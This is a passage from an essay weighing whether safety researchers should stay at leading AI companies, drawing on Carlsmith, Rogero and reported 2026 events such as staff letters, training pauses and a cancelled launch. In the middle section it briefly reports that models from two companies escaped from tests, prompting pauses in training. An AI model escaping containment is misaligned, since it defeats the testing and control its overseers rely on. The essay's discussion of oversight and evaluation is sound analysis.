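His conditions for leaving are less precise. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he may otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he can't do the public writing he wants to do, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also says he hopes that if he decides joining was a mistake, he will admit it and leave, and he plans to arrange his finances so he can afford to. If he leaves, he expects it will most likely be for better work elsewhere.

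Only the condition about writing is easy to check, and the conditions include no decision by Anthropic about its models that would make him resign. He thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. One reader asked what circumstances would make dropping out a good idea. An insider who can't answer that question may not notice when the company should drop out.

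Another commenter said the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". This commenter accused Carlsmith of "tying himself in knots" to defend a job he knew, deep down, to be unconscionable. He had also ignored an obvious alternative, the commenter said, which was to oppose the company by working for an international treaty. Someone with no stake in the matter replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed about how strong the objections were, and was inclined to agree with him.

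The reply is fair about sincerity, since people can list objections to their own decision without admitting that it is wrong. But motivated reasoning is usually sincere, and it changes how strong each objection seems. The complaint about alternatives is harder to answer. Carlsmith argues that people inside AI companies can also help to restrain AI, and that nobody should rely on restraint alone. But he chose not to explain how his job compares with the other work he could do, though he says much of his uncertainty is about that comparison. He did at least publish his views before he started, so others can see whether they change.

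### Could an insider sound the alarm?

Joe Rogero tells every software engineer who asks that they should not work at a leading AI company. He argues that these companies mainly produce research that makes AI more powerful, and that most of their safety work enables or excuses the next model. One of his examples is training models on people's ratings of their answers, which helped turn chatbots into a product. He also doubts that a newcomer could steer a company, because she would have to become influential without adopting its outlook, push it to act against its financial interests, and survive the backlash.

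Some people take these jobs so they can warn the public if something goes badly wrong. Rogero doubts this plan for three reasons. Companies will probably keep the most important information from junior staff. Someone who raises the alarm can usually do so only once, because the company will then move them off sensitive work, so they may wait too long. And even if the danger looks obvious from inside, there may be no single piece of evidence that outsiders would recognise as proof.

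The events of September 2026 support some of Rogero's argument. Hubinger and Marks got attention largely because they were senior, as he would expect. But they gave their warning without resigning, so a general statement of fear doesn't have to end someone's career. His doubt about evidence has held up best. Axios took the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise". A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomed Coxon's resignation and suggested that his lack of detail might make it easier for others to speak, but called for researchers to be more specific. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. It would show a member of Congress that people inside the companies were frightened, but it didn't identify which model to worry about.

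Rogero gives the same advice to people who already work at these companies. His doubts apply less strongly to them, since a senior researcher may already have the access and influence that a newcomer would struggle to get.

### Decisions that insiders may have changed

If staying works, there should be decisions that went differently because someone inside objected. Four episodes from 2026 are worth checking.

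In February Anthropic dropped its safety policy's commitment to pause development unilaterally. Any safety staff who wanted to keep the commitment failed, but outsiders can't easily tell how many did. Some may have favoured the change, since pausing alone would let a competitor take the lead. Three months earlier, Carlsmith had written that people could rely on such policies only so far, because companies can revise them. The decision also made it harder for staff to object to the next one, because they could no longer point to a written promise.

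In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter therefore demanded little of the signers' employers, who could welcome it without changing anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. The letter may have encouraged them, but Anthropic had already called in June for an option to slow or pause development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Staff and executives were also reacting to the same news, made public in July, that models from both companies had escaped from tests.

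The training pauses are the closest thing to a reported success. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated these escapes, partly in response to growing concern, including the staff letter. But the escapes alone would have given them a good reason to pause. And on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than the best one it had released. In late September it again paused training of its most advanced model, according to Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026), a Chinese news report. Somebody inside may have argued for this second pause, but outsiders don't know who, or whether the company needed convincing.

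Constantin reports that, at about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new version of its Astra model, which had failed the company's own safety tests. This is better evidence for staying than the letter, because a model can't fail a company's tests unless somebody there has designed them, run them and reported the result. It doesn't refute Robinson, who was complaining about the company's habits, not every decision it made. The cancellation also came after months of embarrassing incidents, when releasing a model that had failed would have been unusually risky for OpenAI's reputation.

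In the first pauses and the cancelled launch, a company stopped because of a specific failure that was hard to deny. There is no comparable case in which general arguments about the race made a company give something up. The American nuclear regulator's staff also had more success with specific technical objections than diplomats had with objections to a whole policy. If this pattern holds, a researcher who documents faults has more scope to influence a company than one who tries to persuade executives that the race is a mistake. But the pattern rests on only four episodes, and companies have little reason to publicise the arguments their staff won or lost.

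### Who has the better case for staying

A researcher who runs the tests that a model must pass before release, and whose results have already led her company to delay a launch, has a good case for staying even if she thinks the company shouldn't exist. She sees systems months before any outsider does, and her work probably does little for sales. She could run similar tests at METR, but only on the models that companies chose to show her. If Benton is right that the public can't see what is happening, it matters that someone like her can, provided she is free to report it.

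A colleague develops training methods that make models follow instructions. Customers want this too, so the company would pay for the work even if nobody cared about safety. Dozens of applicants could do it, and AI agents are learning to. She has never changed a decision at the company, but she would be useful to an evaluator or a government institute that is short of people who know how these systems work. She may believe, like Hubinger, that the chance of everyone dying is more than one in ten. If so, the argument that a rival would otherwise win the race doesn't justify her staying, because the company will stay in the race without her. She should probably leave, though she would have a reason to stay if her methods were published so that more dangerous companies could use them.

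Some people recommend staying at the company but refusing to do harmful work. In an online discussion of a post by paulb, one participant argued that staff should do this and protest openly, in the hope of changing the company's culture. Someone replied that all work that makes AI more capable is harmful, and that even cleaning the floors at a leading AI company contributes to it. That may be true, but as Lepora and Goodin would say, a cleaner contributes very little, and a researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous model withholds a much larger contribution. By refusing, she also learns how much freedom she has to act, since she will see whether the company changes its plans, gives the task to someone else or dismisses her.

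Researchers would be more effective if they refused together. Under *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an appeal to staff to quit, a commenter predicted that people who went on strike now would lose their jobs, but that a strike might achieve something in a year or two. Someone replied that dismissing expensive researchers would look terrible, and that a year or two might be too late. The reply is probably right about the timing, since AI agents are already taking over some of the research.

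### Signs of a working moderator

A safety researcher who is moderating her company should be able to name a decision in which it gave something up, such as delaying a launch or cancelling a training run. Permission to publish a paper is much weaker evidence, because the company may give up nothing by granting it. Anthropic said in 2026 that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Its staff can count how often it has done so, but they should leave out cases where the product wasn't ready anyway.

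The timing of her results and the company's response to them also matter. If the company has set a limit in advance and stops when a model exceeds it, her tests influence what it does. If managers raise the limit after a model fails, or read her report only after announcing the launch date, she is documenting decisions that other people have made.

Her public statements can be revealing too, especially if she says that her company was wrong to release a particular model, rather than that AI might kill everyone, which her chief executive now says as well. The company's response to such criticism is also revealing. If confidentiality prevents her from criticizing the company publicly, she can still object in meetings and notice whether managers act on her objections or merely invite them, as Johnson's officials did with George Ball. She should also watch what happens to colleagues who object.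 If a team raises fewer concerns each year, its members may have fewer concerns, or they may have seen someone lose interesting work after speaking up.

It helps if a researcher can afford to leave, particularly when her company is about to go public and its staff could become rich, but this shows only that she could leave. She gives better evidence that she would leave by telling someone else what the company might do that would make her resign, as long as both of them could observe it. A researcher who had promised in 2025 to resign if Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause would have had to decide in February 2026 whether to keep her promise.
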